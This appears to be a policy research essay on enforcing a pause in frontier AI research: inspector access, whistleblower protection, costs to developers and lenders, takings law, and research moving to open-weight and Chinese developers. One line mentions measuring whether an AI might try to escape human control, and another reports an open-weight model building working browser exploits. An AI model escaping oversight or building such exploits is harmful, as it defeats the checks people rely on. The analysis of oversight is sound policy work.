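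Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. Still, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which suggests that it is willing to embarrass the company.

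The lack of authority is harder to answer. Anthropic dropped METR's check on how the company divides its compute, which would be one of the most important checks in a pause. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report, again citing the risk of helping other developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. An enforcer would need a legal right to the evidence and permission to share it with officials who can act on it.

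Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to be part of federal legislation. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A pause inspector would have a simpler job, because they would not need to predict what a model will do to find out whether people are still doing forbidden research.

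### The inspector's job

US nuclear plants provide a good legal model for access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site. Its rules require plants to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The plants pay fees to the NRC, which pays the inspectors, so a plant cannot punish a critical inspector by canceling a contract.

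An AI inspector would need to read experiment proposals, code reviews, team messages and the minutes of meetings that allocate chips. Budgets and contractors' invoices would help reveal work that had moved outside the company. Inspectors should also check transfers between teams, because a capabilities group that joined the safety department when a pause began might still be doing its old work. They should be able to attend research meetings without notice, including those where nobody takes minutes.

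In interviews, they could ask:

- Who wanted this experiment, and when did they first ask for it?
- What will the company do differently if it works?
- What was your team doing in the week before the pause?
- Has anybody told you not to write something down?
- Which outside firms send you results?

The second question would often be the most useful, because an inspector has reason to look further if a supposed safety experiment will mainly affect the design of the next model.

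Inspectors should choose most interviewees at random and speak to them without managers or company lawyers present. If only people with complaints met an inspector, each meeting would identify a possible informant. The sample should include the engineers who run the clusters, finance staff, contractors and people who have recently left. Interviewing 1,000 researchers once a quarter, at two hours each including notes, would take 8,000 hours a year, or about four full-time inspectors. Some inspectors would have to be experienced AI researchers, because people without that background could easily miss a misleading answer.

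The larger the violation, the faster an inspector must report it. Under the assumptions used earlier, a company with 100,000 chips could finish a dangerous training run in less than two days. An inspector who suspected such a run should call the regulator within an hour, before confronting managers, and have the power to suspend the job for 48 hours while officials decide what to do. If the suspicion proved wrong, staff could restart the job from a checkpoint and lose little progress. For a mislabeled experiment on a few dozen chips, a written report within two days would probably be enough.

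### Inspectors who side with the company

Inspectors who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their view of what is reasonable. There are signs of this at large US banks, which have had examiners on site for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its supervision. One employee told the reviewers they had seen examiners captured by the banks within three weeks on the job. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

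Inspectors inside a company do little if nobody makes them follow up on what they hear. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In a 2017 review of its own work, the bank's federal regulator found that its examiners had known as early as 2010 of 700 internal whistleblower complaints about abuse of the sales incentives, but had not made the bank find the cause.

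The usual remedy is rotation. The NRC generally moves resident inspectors after at most seven years, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rotates the lead examiners of large banks about every five. The evidence that rotation works is mostly indirect. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before or if the factory paid for the audit. The first finding supports rotation, although the factories may also have improved between visits.

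Changing who assigns and pays the inspectors may matter more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some industrial plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their pollution readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each helped.

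Rotating inspectors also cannot fix a timid agency. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection shutdown, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to save the owner money. Replacing the resident inspectors would not have changed that decision.

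Inspector postings of five or seven years would be far too long for an AI pause. One-year postings, with a month of overlap between inspectors, would leave some time to learn a company's systems. A separate team could repeat a sample of each inspector's interviews. Rotating inspectors between AI companies would do less than rotating bank examiners does, because many evaluators and developers belong to the same small community. A ban on inspectors taking jobs with the companies they inspected would help. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

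### What the law protects

In late September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety group. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from raising safety concerns. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

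*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, as saying that the researchers probably had no whistleblower protection. He said California law protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not those who report to private third parties or the press. This matters for embedded evaluators because METR is a private nonprofit, so an employee who told its staff about a violation might have less protection than one who told a state official. A pause law should therefore name the inspectors, including any who work for private groups, as people to whom employees may legally report.

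California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, added protection for employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and leaves out contractors. An engineer who noticed an experiment the pause forbids might not qualify, and the experiment might not pose an immediate danger.

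California's older whistleblower law protects employees generally when they report suspected illegal conduct to the government, but much of what worries safety researchers today breaks no law. A mandatory pause would close part of this gap by making it illegal to continue the research.

EU rules cover more people, including contractors and former staff, and since August 2026 they have applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. They also protect some public disclosures, such as when the authorities fail to act in time. But the act mostly exempts research before a product reaches the market, so secret experiments might not violate it.

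No federal law appears to specifically protect people who report AI safety problems. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could help if a company falsely told investors it was obeying a pause. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees.

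Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get employees to report a violation if the report could make millions of dollars of their company stock worthless. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Under the same rule, an informant would receive $100 million to $300 million from a $1 billion fine for breaking a pause. Because a reward based on the fine could tempt someone to wait until the violation grew, a pause law should offer more for early reports. It should also guarantee a reward even if the government stops the work before it can collect a large fine.

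### Would somebody report it?

The AI Futures Project suggests that whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough, but that depends on how likely whistleblowers are to report violations. The group would still prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees.

Suppose 50 people know about a secret project, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report within three months is:

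1 − 0.98^(50 × 3) ≈ 95%

The chance of a report within two months, the longest the authority could wait in the earlier example of a hidden site, is 87%. A company could reduce the risk by telling fewer people. If only 10 people know, the chance of a report within three months drops to 45%.

Colleagues' decisions to report are probably not independent, because they hear the same explanation from the same lawyers and see what happens to anyone who speaks up. If they believe a rival is cheating too, they may all think reporting would only help the rival. Suppose the company is equally likely to be one where each person who knows has a 3.9% chance of reporting each month or one where each has a 0.1% chance. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a report within three months falls from 95% to about 57%. Adding more people who know would help much less in a company where everybody is afraid.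 Routine interviews might help more, since staying silent is easier than lying to an inspector when lying is a crime.

The Soviet biological weapons program lasted far longer than the first calculation suggests. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons, which took effect in 1975, but secretly expanded its program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed civilian medicines. At its peak, the program employed tens of thousands of people, though many knew only their own part of the work. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible.

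The decisive report came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then, the program had been violating the treaty for 14 years. Even if only 1,000 people understood its purpose, that is about one such report per 168,000 person-months. At that rate, the chance that any of 50 people would report a secret project within three months is about 0.1%.

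The true chance is probably much higher, because an American company has no secret police and cannot stop its staff from leaving the country. But there is no good evidence that the chance is near 2% a month, so whistleblowers alone are a weak basis for a pause.

American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in the Soviet Union in January 1991, and their hosts denied doing any weapons work. But at the Vektor institute in Siberia, a laboratory worker told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox virus, which the country was supposed to keep only in Moscow. Senior staff denied that too. Kelly learned of the smallpox work by questioning a junior employee directly, which an assessor at OpenAI could not do today without the company's approval.

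## What a pause would cost developers and their lenders

Developers order computing power years in advance and must pay for much of it whether they use it or not. During a pause, they would still be paying for chips they could no longer use for research. The cost to them would depend mostly on how much of that capacity customers would buy instead.

### Payments that would continue

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some contracts may require payment even for capacity Anthropic does not use.

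Anthropic's customers have promised to spend far less. At the end of September, they had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future service, according to the company research firm Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

| Payment | Size at Anthropic | What a pause could save |
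|---|---|---|
| Cloud, chip and lease commitments | $70.7 billion over 12 months | Little, except where Anthropic can cancel |
| Short-term computing capacity (may overlap with the first row) | About $5 billion in the third quarter | Most of it, once the contracts run out |
| Staff and other operating costs | About $4.5 billion a quarter, without stock pay | Some spending on hiring, data and contractors |
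| Electricity | Mostly part of the cloud and lease payments | Some fuel, if chips stand idle |

The figure for staff and other costs is an estimate from Sacra's data. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15% implies costs of about $14.4 billion in the third quarter. Computing and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of that, which leaves about $4.5 billion for staff and other costs.

A pause would save a developer little of its research spending, because most of that money goes on chips it has already agreed to pay for. The main exceptions are contracts it can leave early. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a SpaceX filing describing a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a 12-month pause, it would save about $11 billion, though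 it would have fewer chips when research resumed. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the two companies have since enlarged their deals to as much as $120.5 billion. The same notice period may not apply to all of that.

A pause order would probably not excuse the other payments unless the contracts said so. In 1942, the US government restricted sales of new cars, and a dealer in Beverly Hills gave up the showroom he was renting. California's highest court ruled in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944) that he still owed the rent, partly because the building kept its value for other uses. A data center that could still serve customers during a pause would also keep much of its value.

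Idle chips use little electricity, but some utilities charge for electricity that customers don't use. Under rules Ohio approved in 2025, large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less.

OpenAI had less room for error in 2025, its last full year. It took in $13.07 billion and had costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years.

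### A three-month and a twelve-month pause

Consider a developer of Anthropic's size under the 100% rule, which lets it use its chips only to serve customers. The example makes these assumptions:

- Revenue stays at $17 billion a quarter, about Anthropic's third-quarter level, if customers take no extra capacity.
- Research uses two thirds of the chips, and customers use the rest.
- Computing costs $10 billion during a three-month pause, as in the third quarter, and $70.7 billion during a 12-month pause, as in Anthropic's filing.
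- Other costs are $4.5 billion a quarter. The developer lays off nobody and cancels no contracts.
- A chip that moves from research to customers earns as much as the chips already serving them. Chips that arrive during the pause stand idle.

The split of computing spending between research and serving customers is a rough guess. By Kahn's figures, serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 27% of its computing and infrastructure expense. Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is higher than that entire expense, so it probably includes other research costs. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates $2.7 billion for serving customers and $4.1 billion for training and research, which puts the customers' share at 40%.

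Under these assumptions, the pause frees chips that cost $6.7 billion a quarter, twice as many as serve customers now. If customers bought all of the freed capacity at current prices, revenue would triple.

| Pause | Freed chips that customers take | Revenue at current prices | Left after fixed payments | Left if prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | $17 billion | $2.5 billion | −$6 billion |
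| 3 months | Half | $34 billion | $19.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 3 months | All | $51 billion | $36.5 billion | $11 billion |
| 12 months | None | $68 billion | −$21 billion | −$55 billion |
| 12 months | Half | $136 billion | $47 billion | −$21 billion |
| 12 months | All | $204 billion | $115 billion | $13 billion |

At current prices, the developer can afford a three-month pause even if no customer buys more, because research brings in no money until it produces a better model. A year is harder, because the developer signed its contracts expecting to grow. To break even over 12 months, it would have to sell about 15% of the capacity of the chips freed from research at current prices, or about 80% at half price.

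Prices would probably fall. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3%, between the second and third quarters. A pause could push prices down much faster, since every developer would need customers for its research chips at the same time. Whether revenue fell would depend on how much customers increased their usage. If halving the price doubled usage, revenue would stay the same, and if usage more than doubled, revenue would rise.

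The worst result in the table is a loss of $55 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold about $81 billion of stock in November. It could therefore survive a year-long pause even if it went badly. Amodei has said the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, although a year without growth might be worse.

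A second year would be much riskier, because Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, well above the $68 billion that the developer in the example earns without new business. A government planning a long pause would have to deal with these contracts, but it could probably leave them alone during a short one.

### Which data centers could switch to customers

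The example somewhat optimistically treats every research chip as equally useful to customers. Most chips can handle both research and customer work, though, and Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company could therefore probably start moving capacity to customers within days.

Sites built for huge training runs are less suitable for serving customers. Their owners paid extra for very fast connections among tens of thousands of chips, but a finished model can run on far fewer. These sites may also need better connections to the outside world, and security approvals before they can handle customers' data. Distance from customers is less of a problem than it used to be. A delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter for a coding agent that works for an hour, although it might for a voice assistant.

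Unfinished data centers are the most likely to become stranded, meaning they cost money but have no profitable use. They cannot earn anything until they have chips and power, and few buyers would want one during a pause. Around the end of September, Anthropic began signing leases for a new group of sites, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. If a pause began before those sites opened, Anthropic might persuade the owners to delay them, but interest on the construction loans would keep accruing.

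During a pause, developers' chips would lose value. Companies disagree about how fast this happens. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. A chip depreciated evenly over five years loses a fifth of its purchase price in the accounts each year. Its market value could fall faster, because many developers would have spare capacity while chip makers kept releasing better products.

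### How the losses would spread

Anthropic's suppliers could lose much more than sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, own stakes in it, compete with it and buy its products. Forlini adds that Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, could provide up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

In one such deal that Epoch AI describes, lenders led by funds of the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company called AI XPV Platform. That company uses the money to buy Google chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the rent. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, and the lenders rely more directly on Anthropic for the other $4.5 billion.

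If a pause caused Anthropic to miss its rent, Broadcom would presumably have to cover much of the shortfall. The lenders might be able to take the chips, but the loan would be hard to recover by selling them, because the chips would be losing about $6.9 billion a year in value and other developers would have chips to spare.

The large cloud companies could absorb bigger losses. Reuters reported in November that they were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. They have other profitable businesses to repay that debt, so a pause would be more likely to cut their profits than to make them default. Smaller data center landlords depend on fewer tenants. Filings from TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, show a 20-year lease to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Some investors are also exposed, including one fund with about 18% of its assets in Anthropic.

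Chip makers would mainly lose future orders, since developers would have little reason to buy chips for research they could not do. Electricity companies could be left with power lines and plants that nobody needed yet. Contracts like AEP Ohio's would protect them and their other customers from some of this cost, if the data centers' owners could still pay.

In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also said share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. A sudden order to pause, which the Bank did not discuss, could make investors doubt those profits. Regulators would have reason to ask banks and funds about their exposure before announcing a pause.

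### Would existing models earn enough?

Customers would probably take much of the freed capacity. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. The company also bought expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, which suggests that it was short of chips. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) doubts that spending billions to build the biggest models is the best sales pitch.

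A pause that bound every developer would also protect each one from its rivals' next releases. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work to whichever has the better model for the task. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to its models falling behind in practical quality. During a pause, the ranking of models would change much less, so a developer could stop improving its model without losing many customers to competitors.

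But investors are paying for much more revenue than Anthropic earns today. In June, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion in October, so reaching even the lower figure would require growth of about 44% a year for four years. If a pause kept revenue flat for the first year, it would have to grow about 63% a year for the remaining three. Anthropic's stock market value is now higher than the valuation PitchBook studied, so investors probably expect even more growth.

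Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would have much less reason to fear this if its American rivals had to stop too, but a foreign competitor outside the pause could still overtake it.

A pause of less than a year could make share prices fall steeply without causing many defaults. Lenders need Anthropic to pay its bills for the next few years, and existing models might bring in enough for that during a short pause. Shareholders have a claim on profits in the 2030s, which depend much more on future models.

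The best market evidence comes from Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay. Its shares opened roughly 7% higher that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites an early price of $98.85, after the shares had at one point traded below their $83 offer price the week before.

Investors clearly did not regard the delay as a disaster, but the rise in the stock is very weak evidence of how they would react to a compulsory 12-month stop. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay affected only one model's pretraining. The stock was also already volatile, and rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

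Investors may also limit how much a company will voluntarily slow down. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the company's short 14-day waiting period as a sign of pressure to keep releasing models.

### Compensation, loans and payments for idle chips

A government could let developers bear the cost. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the United States suspended deepwater drilling for several months, and oil companies had to keep paying for idle rigs. BP, which was responsible for the spill, set aside $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs. Letting developers bear the cost would work for a developer with as much cash as Anthropic. It would also give companies that thought a pause was likely a reason to negotiate more flexible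 contracts.

A company with less cash might fail, and a stronger rival could then buy its chips and hire its staff. Bridge loans could prevent this. In 2020, Congress provided $25 billion to help passenger airlines pay their workers during the pandemic. Airlines that took the money could not lay off staff involuntarily before the end of September, and larger ones had to give the Treasury the right to buy some of their shares. A loan to an AI developer could require the company to keep its safety researchers. But the government would then have a financial interest in ending the pause early, because the borrower could repay the loan more easily once it was allowed to develop new models.

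Payments for idle capacity make the most sense if the order stops developers from selling that capacity to customers. The AI Futures Project warns that an international pause without preparation might require countries to shut down most of their AI chips. If the developer in the example had to shut down all its chips, it would have costs of $14.5 billion a quarter and no revenue. Paying the developer only for its research chips, at cost, would take $6.7 billion a quarter.

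Such payments would reward the companies that had bought the most research chips, and a developer might turn away customers to collect the payments. The government could limit this by paying less than the market rent, and only for chips that inspectors had registered before the pause. Under the 100% rule, loans to solvent companies that run short of cash would be cheaper and probably enough.

### When the Constitution requires payment

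The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but a temporary ban on using property usually does not count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sued over a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe, which the agency had imposed while it wrote rules to protect the lake. They argued that losing all use of their land, even temporarily, was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and said that courts should instead weigh the economic harm, the owners' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

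Developers would have a weaker case than those landowners in some ways. They could still use their chips to earn money from customers, and Anthropic has already warned investors in its prospectus that harmful behavior by its models could lead to regulatory restrictions. But the Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. A 12-month pause would not exceed a year, but renewing it would strengthen developers' claim.

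The government could also cite *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), in which the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of American gold mines closed by a wartime order, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. But if officials took over a developer's chips to run their own safety research, the government would probably have to compensate the developer. The Court confirmed in a 2015 case about raisins that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government physically seizes movable property, just as it does for land.

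Lenders and suppliers would find it even harder to get compensation. During the First World War, the government took over a steel mill's output, and a company with a valuable contract to buy some of that steel lost it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the company because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A landlord whose tenant stopped paying during a research pause would face the same problem. To protect lenders and landlords, Congress would have to write compensation for them into the law.

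## Research moving to open-weight models and unpaused developers

A pause burdens developers heavily and gains little time if the same research continues elsewhere. If the leading American companies stopped, rival developers abroad, domestic companies too small for the order to cover, and anyone with enough chips to run research agents on a downloaded open-weight model could all carry on.

### How far behind the followers are

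*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined benchmark index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The count rises every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4.

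Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finds a wider gap in cybersecurity. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Three months is therefore probably too low an estimate for general ability.

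Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' actual lead could be longer.

### Developers abroad

Chinese companies have capable models and experienced staff but are short of chips. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI found that in a single year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

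Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's processors, which significantly delayed the release. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and uses Huawei's to answer queries. The United States announced further limits on chip sales to China in November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as these controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

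A shortage of chips limits experiments more than it limits ideas. *America First* points out that American laboratories have adopted several techniques pioneered by Chinese ones, so Chinese researchers would continue to make some advances even with nothing new to copy.

### Small domestic companies

A start-up below the order's threshold could rent chips, start from an open-weight model and hire people from the paused companies. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, a well-funded start-up could afford it.

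A start-up not covered by the pause would find the best open-weight models easier to modify than to rebuild. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. The start-up would also gain less than a large developer from many new methods. If it raised enough money to overcome these limits, a well-drafted pause order would start to cover it.

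Staff could move to unpaused developers much faster than chips could. California generally does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so a paused company there could not rely on contracts to keep its researchers. Trade secret law would still bar them from taking code, but they would remember which experiments had failed, which could save a new employer months of work. A pause order could cover any company, whatever its size, that hires more than a set number of researchers from paused developers.

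### Research agents on downloaded models

The third route needs surprisingly little hardware. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. Stored as 4-bit numbers, its weights take up 550 gigabytes. They would fit in the memory of one server with eight H100 chips, which together cost about $250,000 in 2025. If generating text uses 4% of the chips' maximum speed, as in the earlier example of a hidden site, the server produces:

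8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.04 ÷ (2 × 55 × 10⁹) ≈ 2,900 tokens per second

That is enough for almost 60 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. The server has half as many chips as the smallest cluster that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would monitor.

The server could run dozens of agents, but they would have little computing power for testing their ideas. Even if the whole server ran experiments instead, at 40% utilization, a single run of 10²² FLOP would take 36 days.

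Open-weight models can already do difficult technical work when success is easy to check. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Open-ended research is harder, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July did it badly. Downloaded models would therefore be most useful to experts who already have plenty of chips, so foreign developers and start-ups would benefit more than hobbyists.

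### What a pause does to the lead

If the leaders stop completely, a simple estimate of their remaining lead is:

remaining lead = lead at the start − length of the pause × followers' speed

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. These estimates imply that Chinese developers would progress a third to two thirds as fast as they did before the pause.

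Followers might not slow down until they had caught up, because American models would stay on sale and followers could keep learning from them. The table shows the remaining lead in months of followers' normal progress. Negative numbers mean the followers are ahead.

| Lead at the start | Pause | Followers keep their speed | Half speed throughout | Half speed only after catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
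| 3 months | 3 months | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 months | 12 months | −9 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 3 months | 24 months | −21 | −9 | −10.5 |
| 7 months | 3 months | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 7 months | 12 months | −5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 7 months | 24 months | −17 | −5 | −8.5 |

A 24-month pause would put followers ahead in all of these cases, and a three-month pause in none of them. The result of a 12-month pause depends on the actual size of the lead and how much followers rely on copying. The last column is probably the most realistic, because distillation helps a developer approach a stronger model much more than it helps the developer surpass it.

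Mozilla's figures on task length also suggest that followers could catch up quickly. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long, but if they stopped improving and open models kept their pace, open models would match them in about three months.

Followers could also speed up. If AI has helped Anthropic roughly double its pace, a Chinese company with equally good models might get a similar boost a few months later. That would offset some or all of the slowdown from having less to copy.

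A compute cap would use up the lead much more slowly than a full stop. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Research speed in this estimate grows roughly with the square root of compute. Suppose the Chinese company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, like the developer in the earlier example, and the American one is limited to 15%:

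√(3.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 0.91

The American company would do research at 91% of its rival's speed and lose only about one month of its lead per year. With a 5% cap, it would lose five to six months. These figures leave out theft and distillation, but they suggest that a government worried about China should prefer a cap to a long full pause.

### Would China take the lead?

Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He would slow development, keep export controls on chips and seek coordination with China on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei backs three bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and agrees with him that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

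The AI Futures Project replies that pacing AI development in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer new American methods and models to steal. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer want forecasters to estimate how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down (*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, 2026). They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the use of American models as assistants.

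In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They said, for example, that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

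If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right, their warning about China also weakens the case against a pause, since companies that depend on copying would struggle to pull ahead of a paused leader. But evidence that a company copied a model does not show how good its own model would have been without copying. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, eight months after R1 came out.

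Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for a November report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry, often to build smaller and cheaper models. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

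An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its account being believed. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

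The evidence supports the AI Futures Project's claim that a domestic pause would slow China, but does not establish by how much. If China slowed to half speed, which is a reasonable guess, Amodei's objection would be strong against a two-year pause by the United States alone but weak against a three-month one. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this, since it would have the United States speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That would require an order that officials could lift quickly and a way to measure Chinese progress without relying on public releases.

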